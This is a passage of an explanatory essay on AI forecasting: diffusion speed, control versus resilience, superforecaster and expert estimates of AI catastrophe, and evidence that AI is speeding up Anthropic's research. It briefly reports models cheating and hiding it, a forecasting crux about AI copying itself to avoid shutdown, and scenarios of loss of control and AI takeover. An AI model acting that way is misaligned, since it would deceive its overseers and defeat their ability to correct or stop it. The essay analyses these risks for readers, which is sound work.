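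Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. But this example is partly evidence against their view, because use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to thinking automatically, without users having to change their habits.

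### Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander accepts that diffusion is hard, but he thinks AI will spread faster than the personal computer. Computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure to get his middle guess of ten years for AI, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage.

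Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most evidence of this kind. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Facebook. They reply that many of these users were only curious, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Two months is also too short a time to reorganise a business. Revenue is harder to dismiss than sign-ups, because firms usually stop paying for tools they don't use, but it still measures the third stage, early adoption, and provides little evidence about the fourth.

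Alexander also argues that AI could help firms adopt it. A company that bought computers in the 1980s also needed technicians, security experts and specialised software. AI that could do most office jobs could provide all of these itself, and could even plan the training of the human staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, the first of which is that advanced AI will spread slowly.

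This argument is convincing where firms lack expertise, but much less so where they lack permission or where many organisations have to change at once. American air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Alexander agrees that regulation is the best reason to expect a long gap, and it accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. But he points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years. He also expects AI to win approval in regulated fields by first succeeding at jobs that don't require approval.

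### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw conclusions about safety, which they say readers need not accept to accept their economics. They argue that people can keep control of AI without first solving the alignment problem, and in 2025 they wrote that doing so did not seem particularly hard. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides what to lift and leaves the heavy lifting to the crane. Much of people's work would then be instructing and supervising AI.

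Comparing an AI's supervisor to a crane operator works as long as the operator can see what the crane is doing. Christiano argues that models increasingly cheat and sometimes learn to hide it. His argument is a problem for this view because a supervisor who can't tell honest work from hidden cheating has less control than the comparison suggests.

For misuse, they recommend *resilience*, or making society better at withstanding harm. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, or keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. If a new model could find flaws in the software that hospitals use, nonproliferation would mean keeping the model away from criminals, while resilience would mean helping hospitals repair the software, keep backups and practise working without computers.

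Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defended this position in May against the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They answered that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. For nuclear weapons, that barrier is enriched uranium, and although it is very hard to make, enforcement has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent, because the basic methods are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A country that relies on the barrier will be unprepared once someone gets past it, and Narayanan adds in his slides that this makes the eventual shock more sudden.

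They also object to restrictions that punish companies for harm other people might do, or that governments impose through emergency powers. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and they expect that if this doesn't change, governments will end up taking the extraordinary measures anyway.

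Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience does not rely on slow diffusion because, as they say, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches a similar conclusion from the weak-links model. A weak link delays the benefits of AI because everything else has to wait for it. But it may bring the dangers forward, because someone who breaks one link can stop the whole chain. Jones gives the examples of AI helping a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

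Defences, however, do have to spread, like the vaccine in Chan and colleagues' example. One criminal can exploit a flaw in hospital software immediately, while thousands of hospitals must each install the fix. The delays that protect office workers from sudden replacement also leave hospitals exposed, so slow diffusion could make a crisis more likely.

### If research inside the laboratories speeds up

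In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 Narayanan was more cautious. He said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He took the possibility seriously, he said, but was not very worried about it.

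A laboratory that uses AI for its own research avoids most of the delays in the four stages, because its staff built the model, are unusually skilled at using it, and rarely need a regulator's permission to change how they work. The need for experiments and computing power can still slow the laboratory down, but it doesn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to change their habits.

The argument that AI's benefits will arrive slowly still holds up fairly well. Narayanan's example is medicine, where clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Better AI might choose more promising drugs, but researchers would still have to wait to see how the drugs affected patients. Faster progress in a laboratory would not modernise air traffic control either. Unless AI could get round such obstacles, most people would probably see its effects on their jobs and health long after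 the laboratory developed the capability.

If AI capabilities rose suddenly, their slow spread would offer little reassurance about danger. Loss of control could begin inside the company developing the AI, before it had released anything, and a small group could use an unreleased model to seize power. Resilience, the remedy Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, takes years to build, and there would be less time to build it because each new capability would arrive sooner.

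Narayanan's remaining defence is that the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a company's AI tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps whatever works, a process researchers have been automating for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects AI to remain much better at work that a program can check, such as making a model faster or more efficient, than at work that needs originality. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list among their most important in *at a glance* argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

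But in Tadepalli's model of the software loop, efficiency was usually the tighter constraint, and Narayanan accepts that AI might soon improve it greatly. If AI did, the main obstacle left in that model would be the research tasks AI still can't do, including those that need originality. How quickly hospitals, insurers and governments adopt AI has little effect on when it will learn to do those tasks.

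## The view of generalist forecasters that catastrophe is unlikely

Most of the forecasters discussed so far work on AI. They know the subject, but someone who thought AI unimportant would probably have chosen another career. Superforecasters approach AI as they would an election or the price of oil, and most of those who have studied the question think AI is very unlikely to kill a large share of humanity this century. They still thought so after four months of debate with experts who were much more worried.

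### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these two numbers, but it also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

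The tournament had 59 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's arguments, and its members revised their forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

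The institute paid people for accurate short-run forecasts and for persuasive written arguments, but neither reward works for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already pointed out that tournaments depend on feedback and that existential risk provides very little. For every question that ran past 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted these answers best earned more. The best way to predict the others' answers should be to find the truth, provided the others are trying hard to find it too.

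Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts has a weakness. Suppose a forecaster has a good reason, which nobody else has noticed, to put a danger at 10%, and she knows the others will say 1%. She will earn the most by predicting that they will say 1%. She can still give 10% as her own forecast, but she gets no reward for being right.

The forecasters who were best at predicting other forecasters' answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, also gave the lowest chances of extinction from AI. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median chance of 0.088% by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting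 other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

### What the two groups concluded

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as anything that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median estimates for 2100. The experts are AI experts in the first two rows and experts in all the fields in the last two.

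| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. But they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, while an AI could hunt them down.

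The tournament's definition of extinction is narrow. If AI permanently took all power from people but left a million of them alive, that would not count. The definition fits the forecast of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die, much better than it fits Christiano's worry about irreversible loss of control. Someone could agree with Christiano and still give a very low probability of extinction.

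*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the Forecasting Research Institute paid participants to be persuasive. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One remembered his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and said that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions were far too many. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

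Events won't settle the matter soon either. A forecaster who gives a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 gives survival a 99.62% chance, and one who gives extinction a 3% chance gives survival 97%. Survival to 2100 would therefore favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.03.

An unlikely danger can still deserve attention. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an expected 30 million deaths. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

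### Why the superforecasters were not more worried

Superforecasters usually begin with base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. No technology has come close to killing everyone. According to McCluskey, many of his colleagues also thought people had overhyped AI for 75 years, always predicting human-level machines in about 30 years. They remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted, and concluded that people who expect the most from a new technology are usually wrong.

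Base rates are a good guide where there is a long record. Both groups used them for natural pandemics, for example, and their estimates differed by only a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for extinction from AI. Base rates are harder to choose for AI because forecasters disagree about what it is similar to. Sceptics compare it to the internet, while worried forecasters compare it to the arrival of a more intelligent species and point out that large mammals died out on most continents after people reached them. Forecasters can't tell from history which comparison is right, so their choice of base rate partly reflects an opinion they already had.

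Many superforecasters also thought it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would gain little by spending resources to find them, and that people would use AI to defend themselves. The worried forecasters answered with a list of possible weapons, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. In some of their scenarios, an AI would kill people without intending to, by using up resources they need or by cooling the planet so that its computers ran better. The sceptics' argument is strong against extinction as the tournament defined it, but does little to rule out a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, which they themselves considered more than five times as likely as extinction.

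A third reason was that people would not put AI in charge of any essential system, because the danger would be obvious. Others replied that people would do it anyway, because AI would run those systems much more efficiently.

The sceptics also expected society to respond, with governments regulating AI, safety research continuing to grow, and AI helping with that research. The other side thought safety research was falling behind, and that people might have only a few chances to get safety right if takeoff was fast. This part of the disagreement about catastrophe depends on speed, because warnings are useful if there is a year or two to act on them, but not if the next model arrives in a month and is already uncontrollable.

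Little of this depends on doubting that AGI will come, since most people in both groups thought it likely by 2100. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or was transforming the world just as profoundly.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
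| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the tournament's figures because fewer people answered the later survey. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume AGI, but the experts' estimate is still six times as high. For outcomes by 2200, the experts' estimate is only a little over twice as high.

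### Whether the numbers can bear much weight

The experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so unusually ready to believe in the end of the world. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, complained that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with.

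The format of the question also affects people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. This may be because a percentage sign leads people to pick a number between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An institute employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand. The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is therefore more trustworthy than either estimate.

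Not all generalists agree with the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an exceptionally good record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%. People could survive a takeover, but that could explain the whole difference only if the superforecasters thought AI would almost always leave people alive.

Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, found the tournament uncomfortable because he tells people to trust experts about vaccines, and here both the experts and the best forecasters disagreed with him. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, and said he could not honestly go further because he found the sceptics' arguments weak. That seems a reasonable compromise for someone who has read the arguments, though a reader who has not would have less reason to ignore a panel of good forecasters.

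### Sceptics and worriers look for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the group consisted of 11 AI experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

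The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the discussions had changed their minds. The format is unlikely to be the reason this time, since the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. To see why good cruxes are rare, suppose the question is whether testers will find that an AI can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down.

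| | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe estimate now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (worried) | 80% | 20% | 23% | 8% |
| David (sceptical) | 20% | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.025% |

Each forecaster is consistent, because the average of their two later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, equals their present estimate. If the answer is "no", the gap between them shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 8. If it is "yes", David's estimate quadruples and Carla's rises by three points. His changes far more in proportion, but the gap grows to 22.5 points because he started near zero. A sceptic who starts that low can hardly close such a gap without a very large shock.

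The real project used a question much like this one, about whether METR or a similar group would find such abilities before 2030. The question was among the best cruxes anyone proposed, and the institute calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI actually trying to gain power. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see a demonstration.

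The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's full report covers the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including extinction, huge falls in population and very low wellbeing. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause at least one of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking.

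The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, and thought AI would need great physical abilities as well as mental ones before it could do so much damage. So a typical sceptic thought AI was dangerous but expected people to have centuries to deal with it. The institute picked only 22 participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so the exact medians mean little. But the pattern suggests that the low estimates for this century depend heavily on AI's rise being slow.

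### The institute's panel in 2026

By 2026, superforecasters expected about as much of AI's abilities as the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel, LEAP, answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

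The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the experts' median estimates gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance by about 2057.

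The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would later pick each of several descriptions as the best match for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each description coming true. These can differ, because someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected.

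The following wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, returned to catastrophe, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

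If progress is slow, these experts are about as worried as the superforecasters were in 2022. Even if it is rapid, they are slightly less worried than the tournament's AI experts, who weren't asked to assume any particular speed. LEAP's experts are different people, and include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The institute's summary gives no matching figures for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them and the experts remains.

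Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk this century by five. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk by giving people less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one happened. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

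Both groups still expect AI to do serious harm. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%. If such an event did happen, superforecasters and experts thought there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, and they most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would have become authoritarian by 2040.

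These answers fit MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture of many separate crises better than the extinction figures do. A government that read only the 0.38% estimate for extinction could conclude that forecasters saw nothing to prepare for, even though the same kind of forecaster thinks a serious disaster is more likely than not.

### Economic growth

Economists are cautious too. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* lists the respondents as 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the experts expected significant progress in AI, but their median forecast was growth of 2.5%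 a year, close to the historical trend.

The survey also asked what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid, which separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about the economy. Klement reports that in the median forecasts, slow progress added almost nothing to growth and moderate progress added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Rapid progress added much more, but only people from the AI industry had a median forecast above 4%. He suspects them of talking up their own business. Any extra knowledge they may have of what the systems can do shouldn't explain much of the difference, because everyone was answering on the same assumption about AI.

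LEAP's experts predicted somewhat larger effects for a later date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026, the median expert expected rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The experts expected a smaller gain in developing economies, from 4.4% in 2025 to nearly 6% in 2050. Some forecasters argued that robots could take over the factory work that poor countries have used to become richer.

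Growth of 5% in rich countries is only about a quarter of the worldwide growth that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires, yet these experts were assuming that AI would match the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. They may think the remaining bottlenecks are very strong, as Jones and Tonetti do, or they may have accepted the assumption without working out what it would mean. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, it is not obvious what would hold growth to 5%.

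### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023.

The survey asked about disaster in several ways and gave each version to different people. The median was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same thing. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. A factor of two is small compared with the gap between superforecasters and experts, but it means that the difference between a 5% and a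 10% median in two such surveys may not reflect any difference in what researchers believe.

These figures are also higher than the tournament's partly because they include permanent disempowerment. Researchers' answers may also depend on how much they know about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, and attributed this to many skilled researchers not having encountered the main arguments. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that reading about them would change the others' minds.

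AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. In this argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents called the loop likely or quite likely, 21% said the chance was about even, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023, slightly more than half thought the chance was at least about even. Opinion on the loop had barely changed, although ChatGPT had been released in between and many researchers now expected human-level AI sooner.

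A researcher can watch AI improve every month and still learn very little about whether new ideas will get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or whether a shortage of computers would hold up a million automated researchers. Experience of building AI helps with those questions, but most of the people who answered had never studied them. Their even split is a good reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but a poor basis for estimating its probability.

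## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By late 2026 AI was probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and may have roughly doubled the company's pace. Forecasts of an abrupt jump, or of a century of progress in a decade, depend on AI taking over research, so signs that this has begun make them more believable. But because a feedback loop can start and then fade, the size and cause of the speed-up matter more than whether there is one.

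### From faster code to faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

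Even a real doubling in coding speed would have a much smaller effect on AI progress. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI lets them write it twice as fast, the same work still takes three-quarters as long.

- Ten hours of work now takes seven and a half, so each researcher gets 1.33 times as much done.
- Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so software improves only about 1.24 times as fast (with λ, the exponent for crowding in the growth model, at 0.75).
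- If better software provides half of all AI progress and bigger training runs provide the other half, AI improves only 1.12 times as fast.

In this hypothetical case, doubling the speed of coding makes AI progress 12% faster. To double the pace of progress, software would have to improve three times as fast, which would require researchers to get more than four times as much done. Faster coding alone could never achieve that, because researchers would only double their output even if coding took no time. The gain would be smaller if they also had to wait for computers to run their experiments.

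The eightfold figure could still reflect a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds that if each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, then under standard economic models coding agents alone would more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. One common formula makes output proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is coding's share of the job. If s is one-third, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

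That conclusion is doubtful if AI writes longer code than people do, or code that nobody needed. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. Under the same assumptions about crowding and training runs as before, doubling researchers' output would make AI improve only about a third faster.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 that showed how wrong people can be about how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's summary.

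| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% shorter |
| What developers believed afterwards | 20% shorter |
| What economists predicted | 39% shorter |
| What machine-learning experts predicted | 38% shorter |
| What METR measured | 19% longer |

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a developer using AI took 119 minutes and afterward thought it had taken 80. METR looked at 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' high standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. It couldn't entirely rule out that the experiment's design had affected the result, but thought this was unlikely to be the main cause.

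The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown doesn't show anything about how the much more capable agents of late 2026 affect speed. But people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They voted with emoji on Slack (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

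Even an accurate answer to such a poll could mislead. Suppose an engineer asks AI for a set of charts that would have taken her two weeks by hand, and gets them in an hour. She can truthfully say that AI made her 80 times as fast. But if she would never have spent two weeks on the charts, AI has saved her almost no time.

METR had criticised a more formal survey for related reasons. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey's problems included its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

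Interviews can at least show how the work has changed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. This helps, but how much depends on the quality of the extra ideas, since people would probably have tried their best ideas without AI.

### What a self-sustaining loop requires

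AI could double the pace of research without starting a runaway loop. If a company gave every researcher an excellent assistant that never improved, progress would speed up once and then continue at the new pace, or slow as ideas got harder to find. A loop can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that companies could test. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as AI needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, based on how well GPT-2 predicted text in 2019, algorithmic efficiency had risen 700-fold by 2026.

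Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with finding it. The condition combines these effects:

a + b × c > 1

Here, a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% more efficient, not counting any help from more capable AI. The second effect is b × c, where b is how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises AI's capability, and c is how much a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery.

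For example, let a be 0.5, b be 0.5 and c be 0.8. The total is 0.9, so when algorithms become 1% more efficient, discoveries come only 0.9% faster, and percentage growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates. The condition is the same as λ being larger than β in the earlier growth model, but it also covers the period when people still do much of the work.

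Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

The difference between 15% and 9% a point grows with each point because the gains compound. The best models gain ten points in about eight months, which would make research four times as productive at 15% but only 2.4 times as productive at 9%.

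In September 2026 the loop did not seem strong enough to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it was getting stronger. Their 9% comes from people's reports of their own speed-up, and similar reports were very wrong in METR's trial. If engineers still overestimate how much AI helps them, the loop is even further from sustaining itself. If AI has become much more useful since the first coding agents, the loop is stronger now than an average over the whole period suggests.

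They also distinguish *narrow* from *broad* capabilities. AI might rapidly improve at finding more efficient algorithms without improving as much at other work in the economy, so AI research could speed up without transforming the rest of the world. The research could also stall if AI became excellent at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but stayed poor at others that the research needs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

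Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors had to rely on published figures. Other METR staff examined Anthropic's private figures between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied benchmark scores, training data, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic shared more than METR had expected, but METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

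Its staff had reason to expect a small effect. Progress depends heavily on growing computing power, and ideas get harder to find, so a company would normally need far more of some other input to make progress much faster.

| Measure | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same, under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | none | 1.1 to 2.9 |
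| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | none |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Share of the acceleration that is due to AI | about 80% | none |

The benchmark scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The central estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. It covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

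METR arrived at the 80% partly by considering other possible causes of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says these could not explain why it lasted so long. METR called its judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and according to Brinsa, one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

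If Anthropic's research pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. That would mean AI makes its research about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% share would mean AI makes research about 1.3 times as fast.

For now, the speedup comes mostly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

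METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no significant limit in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which extra researchers can do almost nothing without more computing power. But METR was not confident in its finding, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

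A bottleneck can also stay hidden until progress gets faster. Suppose a company's computers are busy with experiments for half of each day. If AI doubles the number of experiments worth running, the computers can run them all without a queue. If AI increases it tenfold, most of the experiments will have to wait.

### How a change of slope can mislead

The 1.9 figure is the new rate of improvement divided by the old one, so it depends on both. Suppose most companies' models had been improving by 15 points a year, and one company's by 10. If that company speeds up to 19 points a year, its new rate is 1.9 times its old one, but only about a quarter higher than its rivals' old rate.

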